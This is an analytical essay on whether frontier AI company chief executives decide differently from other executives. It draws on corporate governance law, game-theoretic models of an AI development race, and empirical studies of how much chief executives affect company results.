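# Do the leaders of frontier AI companies decide differently from other executives, and does governance change what they choose?

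## What it would mean for AI leaders to decide differently

A frontier AI company trains AI systems at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, run by Sam Altman; Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis under Sundar Pichai, who heads its parent company, Alphabet; Meta, run by Mark Zuckerberg; and xAI, run by Elon Musk. These six people, with their boards and a few senior colleagues, decide when to start training the most capable systems, when to release them to the public and when to stop work on them.

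People who follow the industry disagree about what drives these leaders' choices. Some think the leaders act on unusual beliefs about a technology that they expect to transform or endanger civilisation. Others think they respond to money, rivals and law as any executive would. If beliefs drive the choices, a change of chief executive could change the course of the technology. A new chief executive would change little if the choices come from outside pressures, and anyone who wants different choices would have to change those pressures.

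*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, even if it meant less growth. These companies rarely agree on anything. Their agreement is consistent with both views, since it could have come from shared alarm or from a shared commercial or political predicament.

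### The decisions at issue

When a company starts a training run, it commits to a long and expensive stretch of computing, beginning with pretraining, when the model learns from a vast body of data. Once the model exists, the company has to choose who gets it, when, and with which capabilities switched off. It can also pause work under way, which leaves expensive hardware and staff idle. The company also chooses whether to disclose an alarming test result or an accident, and outsiders often depend on it for that information.

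Fundraising determines how much computing power a company can buy and who gains a say in return. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press commentary. Contracts can matter just as much, especially military ones, where the customer also has the powers of a government. Platformer reported that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him an ultimatum.

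### Boards, duties and control

Under the law of Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, final authority over a company belongs to its board of directors, a small group that shareholders normally elect. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him.

Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care. They must not put their own interests first, and they must inform themselves before they decide. In an ordinary company, they must also aim at long-term value for the shareholders. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) set out in a Delaware ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, that they may look after customers, staff or the public only as a means to that end.

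This still leaves directors room to be cautious. A board that holds back a dangerous product can argue that a disaster would ruin the company. Courts start from the business judgment rule, under which carelessness breaches a director's duty only if it amounts to gross negligence, a standard close to recklessness. So an ordinary company can lawfully delay a release for safety. The law starts to constrain directors when caution would cost shareholders money even in the long run and the directors admit it.

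A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company designed for that harder case. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), its board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware created the form in 2013, but no court ruled on its directors' duties until July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026).

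Cook's ruling concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students, and the case shows how control of a company can shift. In January 2025 MPower urgently needed cash. Two investment funds, which already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million. In exchange, they would convert their debt into shares and end up with nearly 85 percent of the company. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a shareholder vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one, and some of the shareholders sued.

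Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation have no duty simply to get the best price, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. He then applied a safe harbor provision, which protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". He read the quoted words as a bar on waste, which in Delaware means roughly that the company got nothing for what it gave.

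The same protection would cover a board that gave up profit for safety and, very likely, one that weighed safety and chose speed. The corporate form therefore allows caution but does little to require it. However, this is one trial-court decision, and the shareholders complained only about the search for a better price. It is still unclear how a court would treat evidence that directors had ignored the public benefit altogether.

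MPower's funds also received control rights, which are powers to elect or remove directors or to approve or block decisions, as distinct from a share in the profits. One fund could appoint four directors and the other three. MPower needed written consent from both funds to issue shares, borrow more, merge, or hire or fire managers. An executive in that position may run the company day to day but be unable to replace a manager without the funds' consent.

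Start-ups that take venture capital routinely accept a milder version of this. In the usual deal, as *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes it, investors buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack, and get seats on the board. Their power depends mostly on how much they own. The investment firm Insight Partners took one board seat at the software company nCino in 2015 and held more than half the shares by 2018. At FairX, a futures exchange, an investor who owned about 15 percent had one of the three directors. That director opposed a sale to Coinbase, and the two co-founders outvoted him. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all departed from this pattern and, according to Fan and Nguyen, all gave AI safety as a reason.

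### Three explanations of one act

Suppose an AI company announces that its next model will come out six weeks late. The chief executive may believe the model is dangerous and would hold it back even if nobody else cared. In that case, the delay is due to the person in charge, and someone with more ordinary beliefs in the same job would have released the model on time.

Perhaps the model is unfinished, and the company has enough cash and loyal enough customers to wait. In that case, the leader's position explains the delay. Almost anyone in the job would have taken the six weeks, while the head of a company about to miss payroll would have shipped the unfinished model.

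Or perhaps the lawyers foresaw lawsuits, and directors who could dismiss the chief executive told him to wait. In that case governance explains the delay, where governance means the rules and bodies that determine who may appoint, overrule or remove a company's leaders. With a different board, or a weaker one, he would return to the earlier date.

A company could issue the same press release whether its decision came from a worried chief executive, an unfinished model or a nervous board. More than one of these explanations can hold at once, and when all three do, the chief executive has no need to work out which one led to the decision.

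Management scholars call what the position contributes managerial discretion, meaning the range of choices that owners, rivals, law and money leave open to an executive. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research on it, most of which builds on a 1987 model by Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein. In that model, executives have more discretion where the market is growing, demand is volatile and competitors' products differ widely. They have less where a few firms dominate, regulators are strict, or suppliers and buyers are powerful. Spare cash also increases discretion, while a company's age, size and heavy spending on fixed equipment reduce it.

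Leaders of frontier AI companies have more freedom to choose because their market is growing fast and few people can predict demand two years out. They have less because their companies spend enormous sums on computing equipment and the industry has only a handful of firms. The model alone does not show whether they are freer than other executives. It does show that a leader's beliefs can affect decisions only where he has some freedom, since a leader with one available option will take it whatever he thinks.

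The three explanations overlap in two places. First, Hambrick and Finkelstein counted personality among the sources of discretion, because some people see options that others in the same job miss. Wangrow and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which chief executives who believed they controlled events innovated more and took greater risks than those who attributed outcomes to luck. Second, founders often design the governance. If a founder designed a board to be able to block a release, and it does, part of the credit or blame belongs to the founder's earlier choice.

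A real delay shows how hard the sorting is. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model, a stage well before release, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported the announcement and his comment that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei's personal beliefs could help explain his decisions. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity would soon receive almost unimaginable power and that its institutions might lack the maturity to handle it. But beliefs of this kind can justify haste as well as caution. A commentator quoted in The Week said Amodei believes both that powerful AI might destroy humanity, which is a reason to delay, and that survival depends on his company building it before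 less responsible competitors do, which is a reason to hurry. Since these convictions could account for either choice after the fact, they explain little unless we can also specify when each one prevails.

Anthropic's position is also consistent with the delay. It had gone public two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion, and OpenAI had recently delayed its own work, which made waiting less risky. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent that day. Because they were recovering from a slide the week before, the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, but it hardly suggests that they punished it. Democrats had also won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and The Business Times reported that these, with growing public concern, had made safety legislation more likely. If Anthropic expected new rules, it may have wanted to be seen following them early.

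Critics see the warning itself as a form of selling. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described how Anthropic floated the idea of a worldwide slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous. The charge is hard to refute with words because sincere and promotional warnings sound the same, so what a company gives up is better evidence of whether it means them.

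People who watch others act give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances, a bias the psychologist Lee Ross called the fundamental attribution error (Weber, 2019, *Individuals matter, but the situation's the thing*). This error is probably more tempting when chief executives publish long essays about their convictions. A related 1987 experiment by Meindl and Ehrlich suggested that people think better of a company when they credit its results to its leadership, but four later studies in *The romance of leadership* failed to reproduce the effect. The attribution error is a reason to examine the situation first, but it does not show that the situation explains everything.

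### Whom to compare them with

Whether AI leaders decide differently depends on whom they are compared with. The average chief executive is a poor comparison because he runs an older company in a slower market, often with an established bureaucracy and a regulator. Comparing Altman with the head of a water utility would show large differences, but OpenAI's youth and growth could explain most of them without any reference to beliefs about AI.

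Founder-chief executives of fast-growing technology firms are a fairer comparison. They also work in expanding markets with unsettled products and have investors on their boards. A 1972 study by Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor, which Wangrow and colleagues discuss, found that the quality of management mattered more in new or recently merged companies than in established ones. If founders in general take large risks, ignore quarterly results and talk about changing the world, then an AI leader who does the same is not evidence that AI leaders decide differently from other founders.

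The match has flaws. Pichai did not found Alphabet, and Hassabis runs a division of it. Zuckerberg belongs in both groups, as the founder of Facebook and the head of a frontier AI company. Few software founders had to spend as much on equipment as AI training requires, and that spending should narrow a leader's freedom. The case for this comparison also rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Many studies invoke managerial discretion, but Wangrow and colleagues found that few had tried to validate it, and that most measured it by industry and paid less attention to the company or the person.

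Even with a perfect comparison group, the small number of AI leaders would be a problem. If half of all technology founders would delay a risky product in some situation, all six AI leaders would delay by chance once in 64 times, so that result would look impressive. But five or more would delay by chance 7 times in 64, or about 11 percent of the time, and most researchers would not call that a finding. Both figures assume that the six choose independently, and September 12 suggests that they do not. If four leaders move together and are counted as one choice, six delays amount to only three independent ones, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

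Each of the six leaders has his own company and board, so a statistical test on these six alone also cannot separate the leader's effect from the company's or the board's. Adding more leaders, each with his own company and board, would not solve this problem. Studies of thousands of executives can show how much leaders matter in general, but research on the AI leaders themselves has to proceed mostly case by case.

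### Four questions for each case

Two executives with the same values will choose differently if only one of them has seen a frightening test result. That difference comes from what they knew, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to character. Dates and internal documents matter because a leader can easily claim afterwards to have known more or less than he did.

*What did the company give up?* A company loses almost nothing by holding back a model that did not work. If customers were waiting to pay for the model, the company loses revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals. It also matters whose money is lost, since a leader may give up other people's money more readily than their own. Amodei's remark about the six weeks is an estimate by an interested party. A better measure would be how far rivals advanced in the meantime.

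Those who could force a leader's decision include the board, an investor with a veto, a supplier, a court and a government. They can influence the leader without using that power, because a leader who expects to lose a fight may give way before it starts. In November Amodei was asking Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. The government did not yet have that power, so he was not obeying it, though he may have been anticipating it.

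*Did the leader act before or after outside exposure?* A company that reports its own accident before anyone else knows about it takes a risk that a company answering a journalist's questions does not. But a leader can also speak first because he knows a story is coming, so it helps to know when the company learned of the problem, when it acted, and when it had reason to expect that others would find out. Amodei announced the November delay after months of public alarm and after OpenAI's delays, so it is weaker evidence about him than the same decision would have been in a quiet year.

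## What models of competition and control predict

Economists often analyze such decisions by starting with an assumed motive, working out how well each choice serves it, and calculating what a rational decision-maker would do. If ordinary profit-seekers in a race would act as AI leaders do, unusual beliefs aren't needed to explain the leaders' conduct.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and later work still builds on it. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own s and otherwise ends in disaster. The other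 teams' precautions don't affect this risk.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anyone's project ends in disaster. The e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because it gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally careful rival does. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, which gives

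s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because differences in skill then outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins and only has to deter the runner-up. If it leads by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by accepting a safety level Δ below the leader's. That isn't worthwhile once the leader's safety level is down to Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. A narrow lead therefore makes the winning project less safe.

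For μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of knowledge surprised the three researchers. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in their model, although when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less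 likely to win against more rivals.

This model has no chief executives, but a leader's beliefs can still enter through e, the level of enmity. Someone who thinks a rival would misuse a powerful system will act as though enmity were high. If Amodei believes that his company must build powerful AI first, the model predicts that his worry about rivals will make him take more risks.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. If companies could survive a rival's accident, losing the race would hurt them less and they would have less reason to cut corners.

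*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

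*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies take 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability falls to about 4 percent. They move faster when racing because each company gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds.

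These figures are weak evidence that real companies race, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that they would choose the assumed speed. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of sensitivity leads them to choose that speed. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone.

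### What can reward caution

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not usually compete by abandoning safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, attributes this mostly to customers, liability law and regulation, which make carelessness expensive. AI companies have the same reasons to be careful. Customers may pay more for a safe product, and an accident can bring lawsuits, a damaged reputation and stricter rules.

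The authors expected these rewards to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the company may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company or its insurer could pay for. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation.

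Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is always valuable. A company that enters later can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulation. They presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Companies may do better by being careful together. In an illustrative case with two companies, each gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are hasty. If only one is careful, it gets nothing and the hasty one gets 8. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful. It then gets 10p on average by being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) by being hasty, so being careful is the better choice if p is above two-thirds.

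If liability law takes 2 from whatever a hasty company earns, the trust required falls to one-third. But if a hasty company earned 12 against a careful rival in the original case, no amount of trust would be enough. Askell and colleagues identify the same five influences on cooperation: trust in the other company, the value of both being careful, the loss from being careful alone, the gain from exploiting a careful rival, and the loss when both are hasty.

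One analysis assumes that companies seek only profit and describes this as a worst case, because other motives rarely push against responsible development. Enmity is an important exception, since a leader who fears what a rival would do if it won has a reason besides profit to move faster.

Models in which firms choose only once also leave out their ability to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Once capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

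The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, restraint doesn't last because either firm gains by racing. If it is above 1, all-out racing isn't stable because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, either a race or a truce can be stable under the same payoffs. In a truce, the firm in front waits for the other, and both then advance at the pace of safety research.

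In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and it ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Both would have gained if the rival had slowed down too. An executive in this position could affect the outcome without having unusual values, because rivals believe his promise to wait. Public calls for a joint slowdown might therefore do more than generate publicity, at least among companies that can check on each other.

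Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a truce harder to keep, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that ignorance is safest, but their teams choose only once, so a front-runner can use knowledge only to judge how close it is to defeat. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond if a rival breaks the truce, and the threat of a response works only if they find out in time. Companies that release models every few months are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so disclosure is more valuable than the 2013 model implies.

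Both models assume rational players, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

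Participants facing a maximum of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 percent. Participants' measured taste for risk did not predict their choices either. They chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so, and tended to when they were behind. These results tentatively suggest that the players' situation mattered more than their personality. However, the researchers had not planned these later analyses in advance, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some of them. People who opened with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, so personality may still have mattered. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone.

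### Owners, managers and the room to choose

The race models treat a company as one decision-maker, whereas agency theory starts from the conflict between its owners and managers. The owners (principals) hire managers (agents) who know more about the business and want different things. Managers may spend the owners' money on perks or on acquisitions that make their own jobs more prestigious. They may also refuse risks that investors with many other holdings would welcome, because their careers depend on one company. Owners try to limit these problems with share-based pay, a watchful board and debt payments that leave managers less of the company's cash to spend.

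When the chief executive of an AI company gives up profit by holding back a product that could harm the public, an investor who cares only about returns sees a manager indulging his own preferences at the owners' expense. Tying his pay to the share price would push him to release the product, unless an accident would hurt shareholders badly enough to make caution worthwhile for them too. The public is not a principal and cannot fire him, so solving the company's agency problem can make it more dangerous to outsiders.

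Agency theorists tend to see managers' freedom as something for owners to contain, while Hambrick and Finkelstein asked how much of it a manager has. In their account, a chief executive has discretion if he is aware of several courses of action that fall within the "zone of acceptance of powerful parties". *(How) Does discretion change over time?* (Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst, 2013) describes this as the overlap between the options he sees and the options those parties would tolerate. An executive therefore has no discretion if the board would veto every option he sees, or if he sees none.

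Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst complain that most research has measured only what powerful parties would tolerate, and so has treated managers as identical. When deciding whether to release an AI model, leaders may differ in the options they think of. A leader who sees only release and cancellation may find that investors won't accept cancellation. Another might think of giving the model to a few customers first, or of disabling its riskiest capability, and investors might accept either. The two leaders could make different decisions even if they care equally about safety.

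### One release, worked through

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for a real model. Releasing a model would gain the company G = $5 billion, but it carries a p = 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company L = $100 billion and the public H = $1,000 billion. The leader gives public harm a weight w. At w = 0 he cares only about the company, and at w = 1 a dollar lost by the public matters to him as much as a dollar lost by the company.

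With probability r, a rival will expose the public to the same risk if this company holds back. The company's own release therefore adds to the public's danger only in the other 1 − r of cases. The leader releases the model if

G > pL + (1 − r)pwH.

In billions of dollars, this is 5 > 1 + 10w(1 − r), or w < 0.4/(1 − r).

| Weight on public harm (w) | Chance that a rival causes the risk anyway (r) | Expected cost the leader counts | Decision |
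|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1bn | Release |
| 0.5 | 0 | $6bn | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $3.5bn | Release |
| 1 | 0.5 | $6bn | Hold back |
| 1 | 0.7 | $4bn | Release |

When r is above 0.6, even a leader who gives public harm its full weight releases the model. Two such leaders could both release, even though each would prefer that neither did. If each expects the other to release, both do, which confirms their expectations, but if each expects the other to wait, both wait. An observer who saw only the two releases might wrongly conclude that neither leader cared about the public.

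A board can change the result by replacing the leader's weight with its own. Suppose there is no rival and the leader has w = 0.2. He counts a cost of $3 billion and wants to release the model. A board with w = 0.8 counts $9 billion and wants to stop him. If the board can block the release or dismiss him in time, the company does not release the model.

The threat of dismissal alone may be enough to prevent a release. The leader expects a net gain of $2 billion from release. If losing his job would matter to him as much as a $4 billion loss to the company, he will decide not to release once he thinks doing so would more likely than not get him dismissed.

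But suppose the leader is the cautious one and the board has w = 0.2. The same power of dismissal now leads to a release. To predict what a strong board will do, one has to know what its members want and what they know about the model. As a practical test, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks for a named person who can stop a release, not merely recommend a delay, and for evidence that someone has used that power or tested it under independent observation.

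A board cannot control other companies. At r = 0.7, even the board with w = 0.8 counts a cost of only $3.4 billion and approves the release. A rule that reliably kept rivals from releasing would bring r back to zero, and the board would again hold back, as would a leader with w = 0.5. A leader with w = 0.2 would still release unless the rule also bound his company.

Liability works differently because it does not depend on what rivals do. If the law made the company pay enough of the public's losses to raise L above $500 billion, even a leader with w = 0 would hold back. But, as Askell and colleagues noticed, a company cannot pay more than it has, so its leader may ignore losses beyond that point.

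The example also treats the decision as all or nothing, while real companies often delay. Suppose waiting six weeks would cost $0.4 billion, and the extra tests would halve the chance of an accident, cutting the company's own expected loss by $0.5 billion. Even a leader with no concern for the public would wait. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that a leader cares about the public, unless it costs the company clearly more than it cuts from the company's own expected loss.

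### Where leaders may have more freedom

Frontier AI has few serious competitors. In most versions of the race model, this reduces the pressure, and members of a small group can also monitor each other and respond when one breaks a promise. However, the pressure also depends on how close the competitors are. In the 2013 model, a narrow lead makes the front-runner careless, and Amodei describes such a lead when he says that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

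These race models leave out money. A company with large reserves can survive losing a season's sales, so it can wait when a poorer company would have to ship. It has less freedom to wait if it has already promised much of that money to suppliers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. Anthropic's $81 billion public offering would cover less than a sixth of that sum.

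The value of a lead is also unclear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose to race or pause. If they start level and only one races, its chance of winning depends on technological uncertainty, σ. Under the paper's formula and its assumed safety level for a racer, racing raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent at σ = 0.1. At σ = 1, where luck decides most of the outcome, racing raises it only to 54 percent, so a leader gives up little by waiting.

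The prize for winning the AI race may be smaller than race models assume. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that AI competition has no fixed endpoint, that rivals quickly copy what a front-runner learns, and that there are few network effects (advantages a product gains from having many users) to keep a first mover ahead. If so, leaders who still believe in a decisive prize would race anyway, and their beliefs would explain more of their behavior than their actual position does.

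Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms release too early, especially when their systems are alike. But a firm may also wait so that a rival takes the risk of releasing first and reveals the dangers. From outside, this would look like restraint, though the two should be easier to tell apart after the rival's release. If that launch is trouble-free, a company that was waiting to learn from it would follow soon after, while a leader worried about their own company's model would still want to finish testing it.

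## What studies of thousands of executives show

Models like these predict what a rational executive would do, but they cannot show whether it matters in practice who holds the job. Since 1972, management scholars have used company records to estimate the CEO effect, the share of the differences in company results that they attribute statistically to who the chief executive is.

### Dividing up the differences in profit

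Some companies earn more than others, and most do better in some years than in others. Variance measures how widely these results spread around their average. Researchers use a variance decomposition to divide that spread among the year (since a recession hurts nearly every company), the industry, the company and the chief executive, and they call the remainder unexplained.

In the traditional version, researchers add these influences one at a time. They first predict every result from the average for its year and calculate how much of the variance this explains. Then they add the average for each industry, each company and finally each chief executive. They attribute each improvement in the prediction to the influence they have just added, so they credit chief executives only with variance that year, industry and company don't explain.

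*How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) gives the example of a company with three chief executives who serve equally long. The company scores 5 on some measure under the first, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Its average is 9, so the three differ from it by −4, +1 and +3. The CEO effect is large when many chief executives differ from their company's average in this way. It measures the size of these differences in either direction, not whether the chief executives are good at the job.

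The longest study of this kind is by Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* They collected 18,467 annual results from 1,015 American public companies in 30 industries, covering 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Besides the traditional method, they used multilevel modeling, which estimates the influences together and allows for the fact that chief executives belong to companies and companies to industries. It divided the variance in return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) as follows:

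| Influence | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 12.1% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Company | 44.4% | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Chief executive | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Unexplained | 25.7% | 52.9% | 54.9% |

The traditional method gave smaller CEO effects, but they also grew, from 7.8 to 15.7 percent. Over the same decades, the press and company boards came to treat chief executives as far more important. Quigley and Hambrick argue that they may have done so partly because chief executives really mattered more.

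However, the unexplained share more than doubled. Profits became much more erratic, and industry and company became poor predictors of them. Chief executives may have gained influence, or some of the new volatility may have coincided with their terms by chance.

Other comparisons suggest that the CEO effect should be large at AI companies. Quigley and Hambrick cite earlier research that found a larger effect in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, and a far larger one in the United States than in Japan.

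### How much of this is luck

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that earlier researchers had mistaken luck for leadership. If annual profits were rolls of a die, a chief executive's average over five years would often be well above or below the expected 3.5, making the executive look gifted or hopeless by chance.

*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) describes a test by Fitza and then disputes it. Fitza first used the traditional method on real companies and found a CEO effect, the share of variance in profit attributed to chief executives, of 17.7 percent. He then kept the same companies, industries and terms in office but replaced every profit figure with a random number. The CEO effect should have disappeared, but it averaged 13.3 percent over 100 trials. He concluded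 that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent of the variance could clearly be attributed to chief executives rather than chance.

Quigley and Graffin repeated the simulation and got a similar result, but they rejected Fitza's interpretation. The model fits a separate number for each chief executive, which improves the overall fit even when the data are random. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the model had 2,228 more numbers to fit than it would with company averages alone. With 20,348 observations, those extra numbers should explain about 11 percent of the variation in random data, which matches their simulation.

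A standard correction, adjusted R-squared, allows for these extra numbers. It reduced the CEO effect to zero in the random data, but only from 18 to 13 percent in the real data. Fitza had subtracted much more because his baseline was the effect that would appear if profits were pure noise. Real profits also reflect lasting differences between companies, so less of their variation is noise that could be mistaken for a CEO effect.

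The contrast was even sharper with multilevel modeling, which estimated a CEO effect of 21.8 percent in the real data and 0.1 percent in the random data. Quigley and Graffin's estimates imply that companies whose chief executive is one standard deviation above average have a return on assets about 3.7 percentage points higher. The average return in their sample was around 4.6 percent, so this is a large difference if it is real.

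Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck with either method. His first simulation had drawn a new random number for each year, but luck can last for several years. For example, a court ruling against a rival may raise a company's profits for four years in a row. If all four fall under one chief executive, adjusted R-squared cannot separate the executive's luck from skill, because both look like consistently good results.

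Other researchers think the traditional method understates the effect. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) proposed judging each chief executive against the company he or she inherited and the current state of the industry. In the example with scores of 5, 10 and 12, the second chief executive would be credited with a gain of 5 instead of 1. With this method, they attributed 38.5 percent of the variance in return on assets to chief executives. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, repeated the analysis on a sample seven times as large. After adjusting for the number of variables, they still attributed about a third of the variance to chief executives. The effect was smaller at larger companies.

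This method has the opposite weakness. It uses the company's condition when the chief executive arrives as the baseline, so later changes that his industry does not share tend to count as his doing. For example, a product his predecessor started might succeed three years into his term and raise his score.

Published estimates therefore run from almost nothing to more than a third. More company records will not settle the matter, because the researchers disagree about what would have happened under a different chief executive, which such records cannot show. Some of the credit may also belong to other senior managers. In *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019) studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers, and found that the other managers also mattered, though less.

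### Choices instead of profits

A chief executive has more control over what a company does than over how much it earns. Wernicke and colleagues therefore estimated the CEO effect on corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary action that goes beyond the law and benefits people other than the owners. If AI leaders act on unusual beliefs, this should be visible in their companies' choices sooner than in their profits.

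The study used ratings by KLD, a firm that lists each company's strengths and concerns in areas such as the environment, employees and products. A company with six strengths and four concerns scores 2. The sample covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 American companies between 1993 and 2015, and the analysis took into account the condition of the company each one inherited. The CEO effect was 29.8 percent, while the company's condition before the chief executive arrived accounted for 33.8 percent and its industry for only 4.1 percent. Ratings from a second provider gave a CEO effect of 30.3 percent.

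A board that wants a more responsible company might replace its chief executive as part of the change, in which case the board would be responsible for the change. To test this, Wernicke and colleagues looked separately at 359 successions that followed a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement. The effect attributed to chief executives was still 26.9 percent, which makes it less likely that the results come from boards replacing chief executives to change course. But even after a death, the board chooses the successor and can pick one who suits a policy it already prefers, so some of the 26.9 percent could be due to governance.

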